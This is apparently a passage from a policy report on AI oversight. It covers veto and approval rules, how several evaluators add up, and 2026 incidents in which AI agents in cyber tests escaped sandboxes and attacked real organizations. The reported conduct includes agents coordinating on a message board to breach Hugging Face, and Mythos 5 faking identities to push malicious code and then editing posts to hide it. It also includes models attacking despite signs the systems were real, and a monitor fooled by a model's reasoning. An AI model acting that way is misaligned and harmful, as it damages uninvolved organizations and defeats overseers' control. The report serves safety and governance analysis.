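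| Cyberspace Administration of China | Yes, in China | Can hold up public services that have not completed a required security assessment and filing |
| UK AI Security Institute | No | Tests models by agreement with developers |
| US federal evaluators | No | Test models under voluntary arrangements |
| Private evaluators | Only if a contract says so | Report their findings to the developer or the public |
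| Auditors | Not by themselves | Can refuse to certify a developer or criticize it in a report |

The Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and tell a developer to reduce a serious risk or take the model off the market. The Act calls these measures requests, but a developer that ignores one risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

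This power lets the Commission intervene, but developers don't need its approval before a release. Sah and Stiglitz showed that requiring everyone's approval and letting anyone veto result in the same projects being accepted if there are no coordination costs. In practice, an overseer that is slow or short of staff holds up a release under an approval rule but lets it go ahead under a veto rule. A late veto may also achieve little, because although a developer can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

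Elsewhere, AI testing is spreading faster than the power to act on the results. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined the rules of 20 jurisdictions outside the United States and China, including the EU. Almost none of the bodies that evaluate AI there had the power to act on what they found, and only the EU legally required model developers to carry out evaluations. Even the EU's power may be weaker than it looks. Schwab and colleagues discuss policy analyst Anton Leicht's view that enforcement against leading developers is politically fragile.

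Federal safety measures in the United States are largely voluntary, according to a summary of an analysis by Jonathan Tam of the law firm Baker McKenzie. State laws mainly require large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. Several bipartisan bills would require evaluations before deployment or create ways to suspend dangerous systems, but none has become law.

One such proposal is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. The bill as introduced would ban developers from deploying the most advanced systems unless they took part in a federal testing program. Developers would not need a good result to release a system, so the mandatory evaluation would not amount to a veto.

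### How several approvals can become one

A law that requires several approvals can still work as if one were enough when a developer that gets a refusal can try somewhere else.

Suppose a law requires approval from both an evaluator and an auditor, each with the error rates in the three-reviewer example. If a public authority assigns them, an unsafe model gets both approvals 4% of the time. If the developer can instead choose from three evaluators and three auditors, and keeps asking until one of each approves, an unsafe model gets an evaluator's approval 48.8% of the time and an auditor's equally often. It then gets both approvals about 24% of the time, while a single assigned reviewer would approve it 20% of the time.

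A developer that knows which auditor is most lenient can go there first, without being refused by any others, and auditors who want its business have a reason to become lenient. Developers already choose their auditors for voluntary certificates such as ISO 42001. This is ordinary business practice and doesn't show that an auditor was lenient, but the choice would matter more if a release depended on the certificate.

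Hidden refusals make this worse. If 10% of models are unsafe, a model refused by one of these reviewers has a 47% chance of being unsafe. A second reviewer who knew about the refusal would want to be much stricter. Sah and Stiglitz similarly noted that if firms labeled the projects they reject, the next firm could apply a different standard to them. An oversight law could require developers to disclose every refusal, or have a public authority appoint the auditor.

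One regulator's approval can also be enough for release when several countries regulate the same model. Suppose three countries each require their own regulator to approve it. However strict each country's rule looks, the developer can release the model first wherever it gets approval. Each regulator still protects its own public if the model endangers only local users. But if someone could use the model to attack computers anywhere, the first approval exposes every country. The same is true if the developer publishes the weights, since people in other countries can get copies.

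How easily developers can do this depends on whether they can follow different rules in different markets. Schwab and colleagues describe a dispute about this. One side argues that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and change only the documents that go with it, giving European customers more information than others get. This would be cheap because the main expense is building the model. The other side replies that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models apply to the model itself. Making a separate version for each market would be costly, so developers that sign the code would probably follow it worldwide.

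Both sides could be right about different duties. A reporting requirement affects only the market that imposes it, but a developer that trains a model to refuse certain requests will probably keep that change everywhere. A requirement to wait is easier to avoid, because the developer can delay the release in one market and go ahead in others.

When regulators accept each other's decisions, as the British regulator did with the engines of the aircraft that crashed near Kegworth, several approvals can amount to one. Such agreements spare companies repeated tests, but anyone counting the approvals should count the shared decision only once.

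### The costs of waiting and the case for vetoes

Blocking or delaying a safe model harms the people it would have helped. The model might have sped up medical research or found security flaws before attackers did. If only some developers have to wait, less careful competitors may also gain customers and influence, which could leave the public less safe than if the safe model had been released quickly.

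These losses are easy to overlook because nobody can point to the people who would have benefited. In his later book *Acceptable Risks*, Heimann writes that agencies such as the U.S. Food and Drug Administration are expected both to avoid holding back important advances and to prevent major accidents. The public and elected officials have little tolerance for accidents. An official who expects more blame for a disaster than for a delay has a reason to say no too often, and when all overseers must approve, one such official can stop a release.

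Strict approval can also affect what developers build. Sah and Stiglitz noted that if reviewers' error rates are fixed, a project is less likely to win approval in a hierarchy, so people will put in the same effort only if successful projects earn them a larger reward. For AI, this could discourage useful work, but could also encourage developers to spend more on making models easy to approve.

Overseers also face a trade-off between fewer reviews and faster decisions. Suppose three reviewers must all approve a model, and each needs four weeks. If they work at the same time, a decision takes four weeks, and 1,000 models require 3,000 reviews. If they work one after another and stop at the first refusal, an approved model waits 12 weeks, but the total falls to about 2,560 reviews. Sah and Stiglitz emphasized this saving, which arises because a hierarchy doesn't review projects further once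 a lower level has rejected them. A developer in a race would probably care more about the eight-week delay.

The case for vetoes is that releasing a dangerous model often does far more harm than blocking a safe one. A developer can usually release a blocked model later, after another review or a repair, so wrongly blocking it may only delay its benefits by some months. Releasing a dangerous model may do irreversible harm. In the three-reviewer example with 10% of models unsafe, unanimity beats majority rule once an unsafe release does at least 23 times as much harm as wrongly blocking a safe model. If a wrongful block loses one month of a model's benefits, the harm from an unsafe release must outweigh about 23 months of those benefits. Some of the dangers that evaluators test for, such as help with biological weapons, could easily pass that threshold. But if only 1% of models are unsafe,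 the threshold rises to about 250 months, or 21 years.

Approval rules can differ between releases. A developer that offers a model to a small group through its own computers can withdraw it if a problem appears, so approval from a majority of reviewers, or even one, might be enough. The case for requiring every reviewer to approve is much stronger when the developer publishes the weights, because it cannot take them back.

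## AI safety tests that caused security breaches in 2026

Before releasing an AI model, developers test whether it could help someone attack computer systems. In 2026, several of these tests led models to attack real organizations. These incidents are the clearest case in AI so far of a safety check causing the kind of harm it was meant to prevent.

The danger comes partly from how the tests work. A released model usually runs with classifiers, filters that block hacking-related actions. Evaluators switch these off to find out what the model could do without them, then give it a difficult hacking exercise and let it work for hours. For protection, they rely instead on a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that should keep the model away from other people's systems.

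### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was running a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and use security flaws. During the test, AI agents, which are models that use software tools to work through tasks on their own, escaped the sandbox and reached the internet. They identified Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, as a possible source of answers to the test, and broke into some of its systems between 11 and 13 July. In a technical report published on 26 August, OpenAI attributed most of this activity to an experimental model that it did not intend to release, and a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model.

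OpenAI was responsible for isolating the agents. It gave them an internal store of software packages so they could install software without contacting the internet directly. The store had previously unknown flaws and became their main route to the internet. Like the liners in the Fermi reactor, it was added for protection but helped cause the accident.

The store also connected agents that were supposed to work separately. They all used the same login details, and in May some began leaving notes there for one another, at first to ask for missing files. OpenAI later commissioned an outside investigation from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes an attack that agents coordinated over several days on a shared message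 board. Greenblatt says about 1,200 agents used the board.

OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier:

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team at OpenAI saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission | Testing and training continued |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
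| 5 July | Staff found that agents had taken control of the package store | OpenAI took the store offline, closed the routes it knew about and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data were affected |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool raised another alert | On 20 July OpenAI connected the activity to Hugging Face, told the company and stopped the test |

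OpenAI made the connection nine days after the attack on Hugging Face began and 23 days after the June alert. OpenAI says its incident-response leaders did not grasp the importance of the message board when tests resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as missing warnings and failing to act on them. The June alert may have seemed less alarming because staff expect a hacking test to produce suspicious activity, much as the guards at Y-12 expected false alarms.

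The outside investigation provides little evidence about how well OpenAI's staff handled these warnings. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to look only at 7 to 13 July, though Redwood's copy of the report by Wijk and colleagues gives 26 June as the start. Neither period includes May. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and focused on the agents' actions, so the main evidence about the staff's decisions is OpenAI's own report.

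### Anthropic's tests

OpenAI announced its role in the break-in on 21 July, which prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations. All three breaches happened in test environments built by Irregular, a security firm that several developers hire to test their models.

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a simulated computer and find hidden information. Anthropic told Claude that it had no internet access, but it did. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic blames a misunderstanding with Irregular and says that neither of them knew about the error.

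Anthropic had assumed that the environment matched its instructions. Irregular says in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that it left internet access on unintentionally, but that some tests need access to be realistic. Irregular now plans to document each test's setup and agree on it with the customer, which suggests that the two sides had not always done this. Either company could have checked the connections before the tests or watched the logs during them. This looks a little like shirking, but neither account shows whether the companies would have checked more carefully if they had worked alone.

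Anthropic began its review on 23 July, found the three breaches the next day, and told Irregular and the affected organizations on 27 July. The earliest breach, in April, had gone unnoticed for about three months. The two organizations Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything either. In a letter to the company, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, objected that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the breaches.

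The breaches were hard to find partly because they were rare. Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found breaches in six, or about one in 23,500. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts. A random 1% sample would have had about a 6% chance of including at least one of the six runs, and a 10% sample about a 47% chance. But evaluators run these tests so often that even a low rate can produce breaches. At the same rate, an evaluator that made 5,000 runs before a release would have about a 19% chance of causing at least one. This estimate assumes that the runs are independent, which is doubtful because four of the six attacked the same organization.

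The first search also missed a breach from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked real systems. Anthropic disclosed this fourth breach on 9 September. Staff had come across the transcripts in August while gathering material for METR, which was going to investigate the first three. Preparing for that outside investigation therefore improved Anthropic's own search, which the company then widened to about 481 million transcripts. It found no other cases as serious.

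### One contractor and several developers

Two days after hearing from Anthropic, Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had also broken into a real website during a test. OpenAI (2026) reported this on 4 August and said the case was separate from the Hugging Face attack. Meta confirmed a case involving Irregular the same week, according to The Record, and Google confirmed one in September.

Irregular traced the cases at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta to a single test scenario, Calcalist reports. The model had to help a malicious employee of an invented company access the company's data. Irregular normally checks that an invented name does not belong to a real company or website, but it overlooked a little-known one. In a handful of runs, models attacked the real site instead of the simulated company.

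Irregular says the breaches occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. It typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete a set of tests. Its monitoring tools were also poorly suited to detecting breaches, because a model doing a hacking exercise as intended produces logs full of apparent attacks.

One contractor's mistake affected at least three developers, just as the engine maker's inadequate tests had misled three regulators before the Kegworth crash. If each developer had used a different contractor, they probably would not all have had the same badly named target. But sharing a contractor also helped the warning spread. OpenAI had been investigating its own agents for nine days without learning of the other breach, and it found out because Irregular had heard from Anthropic.

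Irregular argued that the cases were "not materially separate incidents" because they had the same cause. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, disagreed, telling The Record that a shared root cause does not make them a single incident. Anthropic reported that its first three breaches occurred in three different scenarios, which also makes Irregular's description hard to accept in full. The error that left internet access on must have affected more than one scenario.

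### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar problem between 25 and 28 July, but it had given its agents internet access on purpose, so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the institute was comparing two simulated networks by having seven models try to break into them, in 122 runs.

AISI was responsible for the isolation. It had judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not reassess it quickly enough as models improved. It also relied on the models' training. The instructions specified which networks the agents could attack but not how they could use the internet, because AISI had not seen a clear need for this. The developers had trusted AISI with versions of their models with the classifiers switched off. OpenAI later promised to review how it agrees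 with outside testers on internet access, monitoring and stopping rules.

In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions that went beyond the test and involved real people or organizations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several online identities to persuade the person who maintained it. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

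On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving its systems. Staff ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. The activity had started up to three days earlier, but AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. AISI told OpenAI on 3 August and published its account the next day.

### What kind of accidents these were

| Tests | Who was responsible for isolation | How the problem came to light | Time until discovery | Main cause |
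|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ExploitGym | OpenAI | An internal alert, after Hugging Face had announced a break-in | 12 days after agents reached the internet in July | Unforeseen interaction |
| Irregular's tests | Irregular, which built the environments, and its customers, which relied on them | Anthropic's search of old transcripts | Up to about seven months | Misconfiguration that reached several developers |
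| AISI's simulated networks | AISI | General security monitoring | Up to three days | A decision about risk that had gone out of date |

OpenAI's accident comes closest to what Perrow meant by interactive complexity. The package store, the shared login and the separate sandboxes each had a sensible purpose, but together they let hundreds of agents cooperate. Some of the test tasks were also impossible, which gave agents a reason to look for other solutions. OpenAI calls this "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". A smaller interaction occurred at AISI, where GPT-5.6 Sol used login details that another developer's agent had left in public during a different run.

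Perrow also thought such accidents were unavoidable, but the evidence for this is weaker. OpenAI's staff saw the message board in May and could have stopped the test in June. As at Fermi, people had time to act and information that should have worried them.

For the same reason, most of these events do not show tight coupling. The best example is one of Anthropic's tests, in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public library. Fifteen real systems ran the package before the library's automatic security removed it after about an hour. A person would have had little time to remove it.

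The open internet connection in Irregular's tests was an ordinary misconfiguration that a check beforehand could have found. Anthropic at first treated its breaches mainly as operational failures of this kind, since Claude had repeatedly written that it believed it was in a simulation. In September the company withdrew that judgment after rerunning parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with stronger hints that the systems were real. The model usually kept attacking, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in a biased way and had been reckless.

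Either a sealed sandbox or a model that reliably stayed within its task would have prevented the harm.

Anthropic's breaches are therefore partly an argument for more redundancy. Anthropic says it had relied largely on one layer, the configuration of the environment, when it needed several. OpenAI similarly concluded that it needs "multiple, overlapping, and independent security controls". Making controls independent is difficult. Anthropic tested whether new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact would have caught its breaches. They would have missed the one by Mythos 5, because the monitor accepted the model's reasoning that everything was simulated. Anthropic's other new monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught the behavior.

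### How the accidents reduced testing

These breaches led two leading developers and two of their outside evaluators to cut back testing within about ten days. OpenAI stopped ExploitGym on 20 July, Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, AISI stopped related tests on 28 July, and Irregular had paused the affected evaluations by about the same time. Each decision was reasonable on its own, but one kind of accident interrupted testing at all four organizations, so counting them as independent checks would have been a mistake here too.

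Anthropic restarted its internal tests fairly soon, but outside evaluators had to wait longer to run cyber tests on its unreleased models. The company announced on 31 August that the outside tests had resumed, so the halt lasted up to 39 days. During that time, Anthropic went without the protection that outside testing normally adds.

A pause in testing is most dangerous when development and releases continue at the usual speed. In this case some risky work also stopped, which reduced the loss from pausing the tests. OpenAI had shut down its experimental model by 25 July, and Anthropic paused some of its higher-risk training for several weeks.

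Anthropic now asks outside evaluators that test unreleased models with reduced safeguards to follow several rules:

- They should run tests without internet access by default, and verify this before each evaluation.
- They should have the model try to break out of the sandbox under close supervision before testing begins.
- They should confirm that the exercise has a solution, because agents facing an impossible task tend to look for one elsewhere.
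- They should state what is off limits as an instruction. "You should not access the internet" is safer than "You do not have internet access", which can mislead the model if it turns out to be false.
- They should monitor the model continuously and end any run that goes outside its limits.

These rules would probably have prevented most of the breaches, but they may also cause tests to miss some dangers. Irregular points out that real attackers use the internet, so a test without it is less realistic. AISI said in August that its staff would have to justify internet access each time. By November it had decided to run future evaluations offline, according to TecnoAndroid's *Claude Mythos 5 attacca GitHub durante un test di sicurezza*.

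METR (2026), another evaluator, reported on 31 August that a first scan of its tests had found no agents attacking outsiders. But human attackers had stolen one of its access keys in March and probed its systems in May. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information and treated both incidents as near misses.

### What the tests revealed

The strongest defense of the tests is that they revealed behavior people needed to know about. AISI makes this argument about its own incident, and Anthropic's experience supports it. Anthropic had not learned from its pre-release checks that Mythos 5 could behave so badly. It had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. In a post on Planned Obsolescence, an investigator of the Hugging Face attack called the attack "a major warning shot".

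Having a second evaluator was also useful because AISI set up its test differently and saw different behavior. Anthropic found no sign in its own four incidents that Claude had tried to hide what it did. In AISI's test, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless after someone publicly questioned the malicious code. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic later judged the model's behavior in that test to be severe. TecnoAndroid describes follow-up work in which AISI told the model explicitly that it was dealing with a real person, and the model attacked just as often.

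Anthropic has since built a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. A later test used a deliberately weak sandbox and more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which could not be solved from inside it. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5 used files or login details from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2, released in November, in 3.1%. Some of this improvement may not carry over to real use, because Mythos 5.2 said more often than earlier models that it suspected it was being tested.

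It is harder to say whether the behavior would have caused harm outside the tests. Anthropic thinks it is unlikely in ordinary use, and found that the classifiers on one of its public models would have blocked its three main incidents. OpenAI found that its models were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in the same kind of test when run with ChatGPT's instructions and software. But the behavior could have appeared first at some of Anthropic's partners, which use Mythos 5 without the cyber classifiers, or inside AI developers, which run unreleased models with fewer safeguards.

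A properly sealed test might have revealed much of this without putting anyone at risk. Anthropic's later simulations show that this is possible, although the company knew what to simulate only because of the real incidents. The organizations its models attacked had not agreed to take part in an experiment, so what Anthropic learned does not excuse the failure to protect them.

METR is independently investigating Anthropic's four incidents under an agreement that initially runs for eight weeks. In October, Anthropic also gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own risk staff, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*.

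The known damage was real but limited. At Hugging Face, for example, agents copied four private collections of code and obtained some internal data. Given what developers learned, there is a much stronger case for isolating such tests better than for giving them up. This could change with more capable models. AISI did well to stop its agents within an hour of the alert, but a model that could do serious damage in an hour would need isolation that doesn't depend on someone first noticing a problem.

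## Shirking and overcompensation among AI overseers

Shirking and overcompensation would leave much less evidence than the security breaches that AI tests caused in 2026, which did damage that investigators could trace. The only sign might be a danger that several evaluators missed, or a release that the developer would once have considered too risky.

Under this theory, an overseer would check less carefully if it knows others are running similar tests, if nobody can tell who missed a danger, and if it faces little penalty for missing one. A developer would take more risks if outsiders have tested its model, especially if their approval also protects it from blame.

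### What overseers lose if they miss a danger

The table gives the typical position of each kind of overseer, though individual bodies differ.

| Overseer | Who usually pays | Does it publish under its own name? | Does it know who else is checking? | What a miss could cost it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private evaluator | Donors or the developer | Depends on its agreement with the developer | Often | Reputation |
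| Government evaluator | Taxpayers | Sometimes | Sometimes | Political support |
| Auditor | The developer | Usually, though details may stay private | Often, from the developer's records | Reputation and clients |
| Regulator | Taxpayers | Yes, when it takes formal action | It can ask | Political support |

None of these overseers faces a fixed penalty for missing a problem. Developers face more legal risk. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over 80 incidents that the state's attorney general said showed a "loss of control". An evaluator that works by agreement with a developer probably faces little comparable risk.

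Reputation can make an evaluator careful, but only if outsiders can see what it did. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, needs Anthropic's approval to publish, while METR does not. Anthropic can still require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can object to them publicly without revealing what they cover. METR's reputation therefore depends more directly on the quality of its work than SecureBio's does.

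Anthropic and OpenAI also choose their own evaluators, so one that embarrasses a developer might not be invited back. This could make an evaluator lenient even if it were the only one, so it is a separate problem from shirking. Personal ties are another separate problem. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, points out that METR acknowledged strong social ties between some of its staff and employees of AI companies.

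Overseers that share a mission are more likely to shirk. In the models of Ting and of Prasad and Tomaino, bodies that want the same outcome have the most reason to rely on one another. Several private evaluators exist largely to reduce the risks of AI, so each might reasonably expect the others to look for the same dangers.

Outside evaluators often know who the others are. OpenAI named four outside assessors on the same day in November 2026 and described each one's task. In a survey response published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), it had listed the US and UK government institutes and three private groups as outside testers. OpenAI said it reported their findings "where possible and relevant" in its system cards, which describe a model's tests and risks. An evaluator whose work appears only in the developer's system card has less reputation at stake than one that publishes its own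 report.

Anthropic does not let METR's team inside the company share its work, even with METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. The rule seems meant to protect confidentiality, but it could also keep one team from relying on another's findings, as hiding the first reader's opinion from the second did in Dutch breast screening.

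### What outside evaluators get to see

How much a second evaluator adds depends on what it can examine and for how long. METR's work in 2026 varied a good deal. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to information about how they used and monitored AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how far AI was speeding up research at the company. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project inside OpenAI.

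| Review | Main question | Access and time |
|---|---|---|
| METR's report on several developers | What risks do their internal models pose? | Internal models, including their raw reasoning, and non-public information |
| METR and Redwood's investigation at OpenAI | How did agents attack Hugging Face? | Six days on site for three people |
| METR's assessment of Anthropic | How much is AI speeding up its research? | High access, with extensive redactions in the published version |
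| Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI | Do models try to undermine the controls on them? | Six people for four months, within agreed limits |

Longer access doesn't guarantee that outsiders can judge an evaluator's conclusions. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative about research acceleration, saying that it wanted to keep information from other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and list which important evidence it could and could not discuss. But another evaluator reading the report can't fully check METR's reasoning, which weakens one of Landau's arguments for redundancy, that people can find mistakes by comparing one body with another.

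Apollo's terms also limit what readers should infer from a reassuring result. In a statement quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo promises to list the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

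Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes a way to allow for such differences when adding up tests by several evaluators:

weighted hours = Σ *hᵢ* × *ιᵢ* × *αᵢ*

Here *hᵢ* is the number of hours that evaluator *i* spends, *ιᵢ* is a weight for its independence, and *αᵢ* is a weight for its access. In Mehta's illustration, the access weight is 1 for an evaluator that can examine a model's internal workings and 0.2 for one that can only question it. So 1,000 hours of questioning by a fully independent evaluator would count as 200. Mehta would also discount hours spent on problems that other evaluators had already covered.

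The hours evaluators spend are a better guide than the number of evaluators, but hours would probably not reveal shirking, just as they did not in the circuit-board experiment. An evaluator can spend its hours on familiar tests and think less about what those tests might miss.

### Who checks what under the new arrangements

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside an AI developer and has almost the same access as an employee. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to having embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that OpenAI would do the same. Later that month, several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes a promise of outside checks. California also passed two laws about AI auditors. The table shows whether each arrangement gives a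 checker its own task.

| Arrangement | Does it assign a distinct task? |
|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | No. Its broad role overlaps with other testing |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Yes, reviewing chemical and biological risks |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Mostly, with some overlap |
| Outside checks under the Accord | Apparently not. Existing assessors can count |
| California's SB 813 | No. It provides for official recognition of expert auditors |
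| California's AB 1405 | No. It regulates who can sell certain audits |

Amodei wanted embedded evaluators to verify that a developer follows its safety practices, report incidents and help assess its models' alignment, meaning whether they behave as intended. This combines an auditor's job with an evaluator's. Anthropic is also arranging for Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, to test models and assess their alignment, so Faculty's work may overlap with METR's.

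SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. No other outside body seems to have the same assignment, so SecureBio can't leave the work to another outside reviewer, but there is also none to catch what it misses.

OpenAI gave its assessors more separate roles. Apollo will test whether models try to undermine the controls on them and whether OpenAI would detect the reasoning behind such attempts. METR will examine misbehavior during OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns from rewards, and will probably also test OpenAI's monitoring. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyze what happens inside models during training.

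Apollo and METR could therefore catch some of each other's mistakes, while each has an area it can't leave to someone else. This is close to the compromise of separate assignments with some rechecking.

Goodfire is harder to count as an overseer. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, as quoted by Mowshowitz, Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work may still make models safer, but it does not give the public another independent opinion.

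OpenAI's arrangement also falls short of what Altman promised. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI often approves assessment team members and can choose which staff they speak to. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. Mowshowitz agrees that the assessors lack employee-level access, but welcomes the program because the organizations are credible and OpenAI invited them voluntarily.

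The Accord may not add a checker. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes it as a pledge to work with "independent external auditors or evaluators", and OpenAI says its four assessments support its commitments under the Accord. A developer could therefore use one evaluator to meet both its Accord pledge and its earlier promise.

METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a weakness in its methods could affect both, just as Irregular's mistake affected several developers. METR can also apply what it learns at one company to the other, as far as confidentiality allows. Anthropic withholds its models' architecture from METR by default, partly because evaluators may work for other companies.

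### California's two laws

Both laws date from 9 September 2026, but their main effects will come later. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the first law, which requires a state agency to set criteria by 1 January 2028 for recognizing "independent verification organizations", or auditors that have shown expertise in assessing AI risks. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. McNerney's office, calls the framework the first of its kind in the United States.

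SB 813 doesn't require developers to hire one of these organizations, whereas Illinois has made audits mandatory. A developer can pay for its own assessment at market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. The agency must try to avoid duplicate work by accepting suitable reports that auditors prepared for other purposes.

CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) describes the second law, which will create a public register of AI auditors by 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may sell audits of whether an AI system's internal controls comply with state law. The law will let people report an auditor's misconduct and let the state remove auditors that break the rules.

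Together, the laws could discourage shirking by holding auditors to a standard of care, as in Varian's negligence rule. The agency has to consider poor standards and conduct that casts doubt on competence when it writes its procedures for suspending organizations recognized under SB 813. An auditor could lose its status for careless work even if another body caught the danger. But someone would have to notice the carelessness, and the summary of AB 1405 emphasizes conflicts of interest more than thoroughness.

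Lawmakers also weakened one of the conflict-of-interest rules. An earlier version of AB 1405 would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final law forbids them to seek or accept such a job only during the audit, so an auditor may still have a reason to please a future employer.

### Reasons other than shirking

An outside check can be thin because the checker lacks staff, even when it is doing its best. After the Hugging Face attack, the investigators from METR and Redwood had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyze it. According to Mother Jones, one of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The team was short of people, and nothing suggests it was leaving the work to another reviewer.

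METR may have the same problem at Anthropic. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expected the team to spend much of its time just keeping up with internal documents. Krell sells security services, but his concern is reasonable.

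Oversight also depends on access and time. Mehta notes that outside evaluators, including government institutes, often get more limited access than a developer's own testers. In early June 2026 President Trump signed an order giving the federal government 30 days to review advanced models, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to PPC Land. The change followed objections from industry, so it isn't evidence of how hard the reviewers want to work.

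Overseers may also lack the legal power to get what they need. Gyges objects that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it gives METR. He raised this objection four weeks before Anthropic announced METR's publication rights, which answer part of the criticism but give METR no power to compel anything. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect; a bank can't remove its examiners if it dislikes their questions.

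The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If evaluators are simply short of staff, adding a second, well-staffed evaluator should help a lot, because the first will keep working as hard as before. If they are shirking, the first will do less once the second arrives. A shortage of staff can also make shirking more tempting, since an overworked evaluator has plenty of other work to do.

However, an evaluator that cuts back on one kind of test isn't always shirking. If METR dropped its biological tests because SecureBio could do them better, METR could spend the time on something else and the developer might get a better review overall. Cutting back becomes a problem when each evaluator wrongly assumes that another is covering a danger properly.

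### Whether outside tests lead to riskier releases

Outside testing can give a developer a good reason to release a model. Suppose the developer thinks a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous and will release it only if that chance is below 3%. If an outside evaluator misses 20% of dangerous models and raises false alarms about 10% of safe ones, a clean result lowers the chance of danger to about 2.4%, so the developer releases the model.

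If the evaluator has been shirking and actually misses 60% of dangerous models, the chance that a model is dangerous after a clean result is about 6.9%. The developer would be taking nearly three times as much risk as it thought, and it would not have released the model without the test. Shirking by an evaluator can therefore make overcompensation by a developer much more harmful.

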